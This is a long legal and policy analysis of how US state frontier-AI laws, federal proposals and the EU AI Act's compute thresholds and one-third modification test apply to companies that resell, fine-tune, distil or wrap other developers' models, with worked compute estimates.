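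The answer is less clear in Illinois. The Senate's version defines a frontier developer as someone who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It omits the words "the person has used", so "using computing power" could describe either what this particular company did, which is probably the more natural reading, or how the model came to exist.

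#### When neither company reaches the threshold alone

Under the own-compute reading, a heavily retrained model can be a frontier model without having a frontier developer. Suppose the original developer used 7 × 10^25 operations and the wrapper company adds 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, so the new model is a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report incidents. This is the best practical argument for the total-compute reading, which would cover the wrapper company. Companies do retrain downloaded models heavily. Cursor did most of the training for its Composer 2.5, for example, though the compute totals may differ from those above.

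New York's law and the Illinois Senate's version partly address this problem by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. Two companies that planned to divide a training run between them could therefore count as one developer. A company that only downloads a public model has not acted in concert with anyone. SB 53's own list of definitions does not include "person".

#### Who would be affected, and who could decide

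Even on the total-compute reading, the 20-person company would owe only the lighter duties, and the penalty clauses would not apply to it. It could also argue that a model retrained solely to read X-rays is no longer "designed for generality of output" and so is not a foundation model.

The total-compute reading would impose more duties on a large company. If a bank with $10 billion in revenue fine-tuned the same model into a general assistant for its customers, it would become a large frontier developer. It would have to write a safety framework and, in Illinois, hire an auditor every year. So would a small subsidiary of the bank that did the same, because affiliates' revenue counts. Legislators who wrote these laws for "frontier" companies probably did not have the bank in mind, which is another reason to prefer the own-compute reading.

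New York is best placed to remove the doubt without a lawsuit, because the new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California did not give comparably broad power to the agency that oversees SB 53. California's Department of Technology can recommend a clearer definition, but the legislature would have to enact it, or a court would have to interpret the existing one.

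### The federal proposals

A federal law could override these definitions. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its binding duties for developers would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Hendrix in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the draft as an attempt to turn the approach of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Most wrapper companies would fall outside the draft for the same reasons they fall outside the state laws.

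The draft would also block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still enforce general laws and regulate what happens after a model is deployed. This division could matter a great deal to wrappers, because a state could not require a developer to test its model during training but could probably regulate a company that sells an unmodified model to the public. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it is development work on a model that someone else has already deployed. Software industry trade groups supported the draft, while critics of its limits on state law included the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge.

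The other proposal is a bill written by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress by October. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), it would set the threshold for frontier models at anything above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that month that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

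Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) explains his objection. Leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, about 100 times the proposed threshold, so the rule would also cover developers of much less capable systems. Large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones, so the rule could protect companies like Anthropic from competition.

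The objection is overstated for the present but plausible for the future. Epoch AI counted 12 developers at or above 10^25 in June 2025, far from most of Silicon Valley. That number has surely grown, and a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. Even at 10^26, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The burden would also depend on whether lawmakers add a revenue test. Under the states' $500 million test, a small company above 10^25 might owe little more than a short public report.

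Amodei argues for a federal law because of the dangers of advanced AI, including biological attacks and loss of human control. The case for setting the threshold at 10^25 operations is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations today may be more dangerous than one that took 10^26 two years ago. The Center for Data Innovation uses this point to criticize compute thresholds in general, but it is also a reason not to keep the threshold high. A threshold of 10^25 would match the EU AI Act's, which DLA Piper (2025) compares with California's, so developers that sell in Europe already have to work out whether their models exceed it.

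The efficiency argument is a good reason to lower the threshold from time to time, but it is not a reason to choose 10^25 in particular. Sacks's concern about costs supports a revenue test more than it supports leaving the threshold at 10^26, since a revenue test protects small companies directly.

### What a lower threshold would change for downstream modifiers

A 10^25 threshold would still give resellers, interfaces and agents no duties of their own, but more of them would be using a model whose developer had duties.

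The lower proposed threshold would most affect companies that retrain models heavily. If a new model took 3 × 10^25 operations in total and the wrapper company used 85% of them, its share would be about 2.6 × 10^25. That is well below the states' threshold of 10^26 but more than twice the proposed 10^25, so under the proposal the company would be a frontier developer on either reading. With a trillion-parameter model, a company would reach 10^25 after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 17 trillion for 10^26. Few wrapper companies train on that scale, and those that do are already the most like developers.

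For light fine-tuning, the size of the compute threshold matters much less than the wording on whose compute counts. A company that fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards would remain far below even the lower threshold on the own-compute reading. On the total-compute reading, the same company would become a frontier developer whenever the original model was above 10^25, and many more models exceed that threshold than the higher one. If Congress adopted 10^25 with wording like that of the Illinois Senate's version, thousands of fine-tuners could have reason to ask a lawyer whether the law covered them. Congress could avoid this by stating whether a company must count only the computing power it used itself.

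## When a wrapper becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The American statutes leave some doubt about whether a company that fine-tunes a very large model becomes a developer itself. The EU's AI Act is no clearer, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. Most wrapper companies use far less. However, under another rule in the same guidelines, a company can become responsible for the whole model without modifying it.

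The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. A later Commission question-and-answer page repeats the one-third test with the same numbers.

### Models, systems and their providers

The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build around them. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose however much compute went into it.

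A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there commercially for the first time, whether through an API, a download or an app. The rules for models impose duties only on the provider, while the rules for systems also impose them on importers, distributors and business users.

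The shop with a customer-service chatbot is therefore the provider of a system but not of a model. The upstream developer made the model and had already put it on the market. The shop may have duties for the chatbot itself, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine, but it does not have to document how the developer trained the model.

The European Commission also treats a typical agent as an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, not as a separate category. A company that adds tools and memory to someone else's model is the provider of the resulting system. Developers of the most capable models must still consider autonomous use when they assess risks.

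A company can also be a model's provider without training anything. If it pays a contractor to train a model and then sells that model under its own name, the company, not the contractor, is the provider. Hosting a model doesn't make a company its provider, so a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's online repository remains the provider.

### When the upstream developer has excluded the EU

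The rule that can make an unmodified wrapper a provider concerns models that the upstream developer supplies outside the EU. Suppose an American developer gives a company in Singapore access to its model, and the Singapore company builds a chatbot and sells it in Germany. Even if the developer has never offered the model in Europe, the European Commission's guidelines treat the model as entering the EU market when the chatbot does, and the developer is normally the model's provider.

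However, the Singapore company is the provider of the model as well as the chatbot, even though it has added no training compute, if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover use inside other companies' products.

The Commission's stated aim is that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act. Without the rule, a developer could ban European use in its contracts, sell to wrapper companies that serve Europe anyway, and leave nobody responsible for the model. The rule ensures that some company always has the duties, but that company may be unable to perform them. The Singapore company would have to describe training data it has never seen. If the model is among the most capable, the company would also have to assess its systemic risks, perhaps with only API access. It would be more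 sensible for the company to choose another model or get the developer's agreement to serve Europe, so in practice the rule works more as a deterrent than as a transfer of duties.

Its reach depends on what counts as a clear exclusion. A contract term that prohibits European use, including in customers' products, probably counts, but merely not advertising in Europe probably does not. Downloadable models are harder to judge because the guidelines treat an upload to a public repository as one way to place a model on the EU market, but do not discuss a licence that lets Europeans download the files and forbids them to use the model. Such a licence would probably disqualify the model from the Act's open-source exemptions, which require that anyone be free to use it.

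### The one-third test

In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable models. Since a company can't easily measure such a change, the Commission offers training compute as an indicator. The compute threshold depends on what the company can find out about the original model.

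| What the modifier knows | Training compute above which it normally becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| The original model's training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that amount |
| Neither, and the original is classified as having systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Neither, and the original is any other general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

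The 20-person company that used 6 × 10^19 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have to use about a million times as much compute to become a provider. Its status is much clearer under the EU AI Act than under Illinois law.

Why make the test relative to the original model? The Commission's reason is that a given modification costs more on a bigger model. The compute formula makes this easy to see. If the original has P parameters and its developer trained it on D tokens, and a modifier trains all of those parameters on D′ more, then

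(6 × P × D′) / (6 × P × D) = D′ / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the test is roughly whether the modifier used more data than a third of what the original developer used. Someone who adapts a small model has a lower limit on operations but also needs fewer operations for the same fine-tuning.

The two fallback values are usually much stricter than the main test. If a model was trained with 10^27 operations, a modifier that knows this figure can use about 3.3 × 10^26 operations without becoming a provider, but one that can't find it out can use only 3.3 × 10^24, a hundredth as much. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to get the figure from the upstream developer or estimate it from public information, and under the guidelines, they can use the fallback only if they can do neither.

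The Commission gives several reasons for placing duties on modifiers who exceed the threshold. A change that large may matter to regulators and to companies that build on the modified model. It probably required a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions again. And if the original model had systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk. The last reason seems to imply that upstream developers are responsible for the smaller changes they can foresee, presumably including fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals.

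#### Who made the modification

The test applies only if the wrapper company did the modifying, which is unclear when it fine-tunes through an API. The wrapper company supplies the examples, but the upstream developer runs the training on its own computers and keeps the resulting weights. The European Commission decides such cases individually and considers that control over the weights may be important. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is a further stage of the developer's own model.

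This factor, control over the weights, favors customers of closed models. A company that downloads an open-weight model controls its copy completely and can't attribute the changes to anyone else. But a company that has a model developed on its behalf can be the provider even if the contractor holds the weights. A large bank that commissions a custom model from an AI company and sells it under the bank's name should therefore check its contract as well as who stores the weights.

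#### The six kinds of repackaging

The next table applies the guidelines to the six kinds of wrapper, assuming that the upstream developer has not excluded the EU.

| Kind of repackaging | Is the wrapper company the provider of a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|
| 1. Reseller or router | No |
| 2. Interface | No, only of the system |
| 3. Agent | No, only of the system |
| 4. Lightly fine-tuned open-weight model | Normally no |
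| 5. Heavily retrained open-weight model | Normally yes, if its training exceeds one third of the original's |
| 6. Distilled model | Yes, if it trained a new general-purpose model; if it started from another company's weights, the one-third test applies |

The question has two possible answers for a distilled model because companies often distill into a model that already exists. A company that downloads a small model and trains it on a larger model's outputs has modified the small model. It would compare the compute it used for that training with the compute used to train the small model, because the guidelines exclude the larger model's training compute.

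### Below the line

The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a company could in principle become a provider with much less compute. For example, removing a capable model's safeguards might significantly change its systemic risk, which the significant-change test explicitly covers. *General-purpose AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and one third as a rule of thumb.

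The Commission's own explanation supports a narrower reading. The page that accompanied the guidelines says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's compute, and that the vast majority of developers can therefore build on existing models without an excessive burden. A company that strips the refusals from a downloaded model could quote that page in its defense. The wording of the guidelines supports the broader reading, but the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company that had relied on its simpler explanation.

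In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), an external study for the Commission's research center, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues start from changes in a model's behavior instead. Such a test would probably be better at detecting the removal of safeguards, which obviously changes what a model will answer, but it would require someone to test the model before and after the modification.

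Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, identifies further uncertainties, including whether small modifications add up. If a company retrains a model every three months, using a tenth of the original compute each time, its total passes one third of that amount in the fourth round. The guidelines do not specify whether the Commission would add the rounds together, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. That seems prudent, since a rule that ignored earlier rounds would be easy to avoid.

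A larger uncertainty is who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier stays below the threshold for becoming a provider. The Act has no express rule. The law firm Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, but the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell that provider about their changes. The firm suggests that developers address this in their contracts through duties to report modifications, rights to audit and compensation for fines.

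Contracts of this kind suit closed models better than open ones. A model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemptions only if anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety reasons, but a developer that required everyone who downloads its model to report any fine-tuning might lose the exemptions. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore not know about the small modifications for which it is supposedly responsible.

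A company probably doesn't become a model's provider just by lightly fine-tuning it and giving it a new name. Orrick raises a possible exception that would matter to nearly every wrapper. It reads the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, as suggesting that a company becomes the provider if it releases a modified model under its own name. But the Commission's test makes a modifier the provider "only if" the change is significant, and a new name doesn't alter what a model can do. Renaming does have consequences under Article 25, a separate rule for high-risk systems.

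### What a modifier has to do

A company that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly modest duties, because they cover only its modification. It must document its changes for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. It doesn't have to reconstruct the original developer's records. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

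Releasing a model as open source removes some of these duties, but a wrapper company is not exempt just because the model it downloaded was open source. If the company keeps its modified version closed and charges for access, it has to produce the documents, even though the original developer may not have had to. A company that publishes its modified version freely can qualify for the exemption, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

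If the original model was classified as having systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too, and the modifier's duties are much heavier. The modifier must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. These duties can't sensibly be limited to the modification, because a company that adds a large amount of biology training to a frontier model would learn little about the danger by testing only what it had added.

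In 2025 the Commission expected few companies to be affected. The law firm Pinsent Masons, which analyzed the draft guidelines, reported that the Commission's AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to give a downstream company systemic-risk duties. The final guidelines call the test "primarily forward-looking".

### Composer 2 as a worked example

Cursor's coding model Composer 2, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, suggests how quickly that could change. Cursor has said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. The calculation below only illustrates how the guidelines work, since a legal finding would require both companies' records.

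Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base model, Kimi K2.5, and made up three-quarters of the final model's total. The threshold is one-third of the base model's compute, so Cursor exceeded it by a factor of nine. Because Kimi K2.5's weights are open, there is little doubt that Cursor made the modification.

#### How the counting rules could matter

Under the guidelines, companies count compute in one of two ways, which could matter for a model like this. For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has it, they count nearly all the compute used to improve the model. For other models, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", meaning the training steps themselves.

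In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, software scores them, and a training step adjusts the parameters. Generating the answers can take a lot of compute and helps improve the model, but it doesn't change any parameters, so the narrower count may exclude it. The guidelines don't settle this. If Kimi K2.5 is not a systemic-risk model, the narrower count probably applies to the one-third test, and Cursor's share could be well below 3B.

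Could it fall below B/3? Only if less than one ninth of Cursor's compute went into training steps. Generating a token costs about two operations per parameter and training on one costs about six, so Cursor would have had to generate roughly 24 tokens for every token it trained on:

6 / (6 + 2 × 24) = 1/9

That would be a lot of discarded text. If Cursor also trained Composer 2 on a large body of existing code, as it did with Composer 2.5, all of that training would count. So Cursor was probably over the threshold under either method. The main caveat is that Cursor may have used "compute" to mean chip time or cost instead of operations, which could change the proportions.

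#### Does the total exceed 10^25?

Moonshot's technical reports allow a rough estimate of B. Kimi K2, the model from which K2.5 descends, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, and then trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more, a mixture of text and images. Only the parameters in use cost anything, so the formula gives:

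6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate leaves out Moonshot's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is probably a little low. It still suggests that Kimi K2.5's training compute was below 10^25, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, that total was about 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold. If Cursor's "base" meant only the original Kimi K2, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold but close enough that the true figure could be below it.

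Under the EU AI Act, the two companies' compute should be added together, unlike under the better reading of California's law. When a developer starts from existing weights, the European Commission includes the compute that produced them in the new model's total. Reinforcement-learning samples should also count here, because the broad method applies when deciding whether a model has systemic risk. On these figures, a wrapper company turned a model below the threshold into one above it. If it offered the new model in the EU, it would have had to notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

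Cursor could argue that Composer 2 only writes code and is therefore not general-purpose. This looks weak, because the Commission counts code as text and a model derived from Kimi can presumably still do many other things. Cursor's better argument is that Composer 2 is not among the most capable models. The Act lets a provider rebut the presumption with evidence such as test results. The comparison is with the most advanced models of the day, so a model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 operations has a reasonable case when the leaders use about 10^27. The provider bears the burden of proof, and showing that the model has good safeguards is not enough. The provider's duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument.

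#### A wrapper with earlier duties than its supplier

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission accepts that a new release may also benefit from this delay, because it treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model, whatever the provider calls them.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and could argue that K2.5 is legally the same model, so Moonshot's duties have not begun. The Commission could answer that K2.5 is a new model, because training on another 15 trillion tokens amounts to a second large pre-training run. Cursor could not use Moonshot's argument, since it is a different company and released Composer 2 in 2026. A wrapper might therefore have to produce documents and risk assessments more than a year before the developer of the underlying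 model does.

#### Crossing 10^25 without crossing one third

The two thresholds also leave a narrow gap. If a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training, so the company normally doesn't become a provider, and the original developer's model remains below the systemic-risk threshold. Apparently nobody has to notify the Commission.

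Such a model can exceed the 10^25 threshold by at most a third, to a little over 1.3 × 10^25. A special rule for so small a range would be hard to justify, but a company that wanted to stay outside the systemic-risk rules could aim for that range.

### Changing the 10^25 threshold

Critics also complain, more broadly, that the threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that lawmakers had based it on the technology of late 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, had already reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that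 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the statute. It can also add other indicators, such as test scores. It can designate an individual model below the threshold as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

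The EU's threshold is therefore less rigid than California's. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold should be excluded, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. It is unclear whether the Commission changed the threshold or designated any model in 2026, but it does not seem to have published a decision doing either.

If the 10^25 threshold rose to 10^26, to match the American states, Cursor would, on the estimate above, lose the systemic-risk duties for Composer 2. It would keep the lighter duties, because the one-third test doesn't depend on the 10^25 figure when the original model's compute is known. For a small company that resells or lightly fine-tunes someone else's model, the change would matter mainly through its effect on that model's developer. If the model had taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train, its developer would no longer be presumed to owe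 the risk assessments and incident reports on which the wrapper's customers indirectly rely. France and Germany have a fair point about cost, but it better supports exempting models that are plainly behind the frontier, which the rebuttal procedure already allows, than raising the threshold tenfold.

### Who supervises the wrapper

Crossing the one-third threshold can also change which authority supervises a company. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities generally supervise systems. But under the original Article 75 of the Act, the AI Office also monitors a system if the same company provides both the system and its model. A chatbot company that uses another developer's model would normally answer to a national authority, whereas OpenAI would answer to the AI Office for both ChatGPT and its model. A wrapper company that retrained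 a model heavily enough to become its provider would also answer to the AI Office for both its system and the model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, continues in that direction. The European Commission proposed it partly to give the AI Office central oversight of systems built on general-purpose models, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists new enforcement powers for the Office among the changes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package also postpones the duties for high-risk systems. A company that provides a high-risk system but no model therefore has longer to prepare than one that provides a model.

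The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

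In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to requests it had sent in late August about their safety and security measures. A request does not mean a company has broken the law. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them built its model on someone else's.

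## What a training-compute threshold leaves out

A company can make a product more capable in ways that add little or nothing to the training compute that the EU and state laws count. Some of these methods need thousands of chips, but a small wrapper company can use several of them with only an API account.

| Method | What the company does | Can a wrapper without its own training cluster use it? |
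|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | Trains an existing model a little further | Yes, through an API or on a few rented chips |
| Heavy fine-tuning in steps | Repeats larger rounds of training until they add up | Only if it can afford to rent a cluster |
| Distillation | Trains a student model on a teacher's outputs | Yes with a few thousand examples; a new general-purpose student takes a rented cluster |
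| Merging | Combines the weights of several open-weight models | Yes |
| Expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model, then trains the larger model | Rarely |
| More compute per answer | Lets the model reason longer, or try many times and keep the best attempt | Yes |
| Scaffolding | Adds tools, memory and repeated calls | Yes |

### Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos estimate how much training compute a developer can save with four kinds of methods. They were writing about the EU AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so their recommendations for amending it soon became moot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites their argument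 to explain how developers can stay below a threshold by reusing models.

#### Fine-tuning

Suppose a developer has a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and wants a better one. If it trains a new model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26, it exceeds the American threshold. It could instead fine-tune the old model on general data with another 3 × 10^25. The executive order left unclear whether the two amounts had to be added.

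Counting all fine-tuning would solve this, but it would also cover a great deal of harmless work. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model's general ability. They used a published scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. That error varies by about 1% by chance, so they wanted a fall of about 2% to be 95% sure of a real improvement. The compute has to grow by a factor of

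0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one round or several combined. A company that fine-tuned in rounds of 2% would pass that line in the eighth round. Since a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, they expected only large organizations to be able to afford 15% of one.

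The 15% figure measures average ability over all kinds of text, but a company can improve a particular skill with much less compute. Google's Minerva, a model fine-tuned on mathematics with under 10% of the original compute, made large gains on difficult quantitative problems. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a training method that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1%.

The EU and the three states have since addressed the original problem more simply, by counting later fine-tuning toward a model's total. The 15% line is also stricter than the EU's one-third test for modifiers.

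#### Distillation and other reuse

For reused models, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate savings of up to about ten times. This is a rounded ceiling taken from rather scattered results:

- Orca, a language model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, while DistilBERT was only 40% smaller.
- In "kickstarting", where trained agents coach a student that may surpass them, the student needed 9.6 times fewer training steps.
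- In "reincarnation", which reuses earlier agents in reinforcement learning, developers saved 10 to 15 times the compute when matching the old agent and 2 to 5 times when surpassing it.

These results don't all measure the same thing. A student with a tenth of the parameters does not necessarily take a tenth of the compute, and the last two results come from reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models. In a direct comparison plotted in the paper, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. A developer might therefore achieve a tenfold saving but should not expect one.

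The paper suggests that regulators either cover a student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 in the EU. The paper also warns of an "incognito" teacher, a very large model that a company trains, never releases and uses only to produce a smaller model for sale. This would be a poor way for a large developer to avoid the state laws, which require a safety framework and reports on internal use even if the developer never sells the model.

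#### Expansion

An expanded model learns faster than a new model of the same size because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected results from several research groups and put the compute savings at 20% to 76%. The highest figure comes from an image model, and the same technique saved only 39% on the language model BERT-Base. They suggested halving the threshold for expanded models or, more cautiously, cutting it to a fifth.

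#### More compute per answer

Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. If a developer increases parameters and training data in proportion, inference compute per token grows with the square root of training compute. A model trained this way with 10^24 operations would use about 10^11 operations per token.

A company can use much more inference compute than this, for example by having the model write many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually replaces about 100 times more training compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but mathematics and coding do not. For those, by their estimate, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

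They recommended adding the computation used to produce answers to the count. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used 1,000 times the usual computation for each answer would count as a model of 10^26, well above the EU's threshold. But they had doubts about the proposal, because such answers are expensive enough that companies may find the method uneconomical, and regulators could hardly monitor the hundreds of models above 10^23 that might reach the threshold in mathematics or coding.

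Counting compute used after training toward the threshold is even harder when a wrapper company is involved. The upstream developer decides how much compute to use in training, while the wrapper company may decide how many attempts the model makes at each problem. If the wrapper company had the model make a thousand attempts and this pushed the model over the threshold, the developer would take on new duties because of its customer's decision.

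Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that all their figures come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. The estimates predate most current models and leave out scaffolding.

### Later evidence on inference and scaffolding

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for inference compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

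If a company increases a 10^24 model's inference compute 10,000 times, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27. By the same rule, increasing inference compute by three orders of magnitude is equivalent to increasing training compute by 2.1 orders of magnitude, nearly the same as Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule and the estimate both rely partly on the same 2023 analysis, which Villalobos co-wrote.

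The two accounts differ on how far the gains go. Ord accepted that many techniques reach a plateau that more inference cannot exceed, but he thought laboratories were raising that plateau quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord judged that OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, might well outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while remaining technically below that threshold.

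These are early-2025 judgements about models that OpenAI has since replaced. Companies now train models to reason at length before release, so a wrapper can probably gain less from longer answers than it could with a GPT-4-era model. The gains also vary by task, and Ord expects the largest on problems whose solutions a computer can check and on work that takes people a long time. A wrapper that finds weaknesses in computer networks fits that description better than a shop's chatbot.

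Cost limits the method less for such a company. Few businesses could pay 1,000 times the normal price for every customer question, but Ord points out that someone could pay a huge multiple for a few important tasks.

The evidence on scaffolding dates from 2023. A study by Davidson and colleagues, which both critics and defenders of compute thresholds cite, estimated that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If that held for a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, the improved product would perform like a model trained with 1 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25. Today's agents use tools far more heavily than those of 2023, so the range is a poor estimate of how much a good agent adds now.

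*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes why features added to a model can affect risk as well as convenience. A search tool gives a model current information, which matters for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that accepts very long inputs can read entire books of specialist material along with the question. Neither feature adds much, if anything, to training compute.

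### What the EU counts

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines is much more detailed than the state laws about what belongs in a model's total. For the 10^25 threshold, it sorts the compute like this:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Safety tests and other diagnostic work |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the company discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
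| Training the weights that a company merges into the model or starts from | Training the teacher in distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something |

The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text. It gives no reason for leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model. One reason may be that the student model's developer often doesn't know how much was used. Another may be that counting it would put every small model that learned from a large teacher over the threshold.

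The rule on merging adds up the compute used to train each model, so a merged model can exceed the EU's threshold even if the company that made it used almost no compute itself. Suppose a wrapper company merges two open-weight models, each trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. The merged model's total is 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. It is unclear whether the second model's training would count as part of the company's modification. If it does, the modification used far more than one third of the first model's training compute, and the company becomes the provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk. If it doesn't, the company normally has no duties as the model's provider, even though the model is over the threshold.

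Inference after release does not count at all, because the AI Act refers to methods of improving a model before deployment.

### A student below the threshold

The exception for teachers makes a large difference to the total. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 trillion parameters on 80 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (8 × 10^13) ≈ 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP

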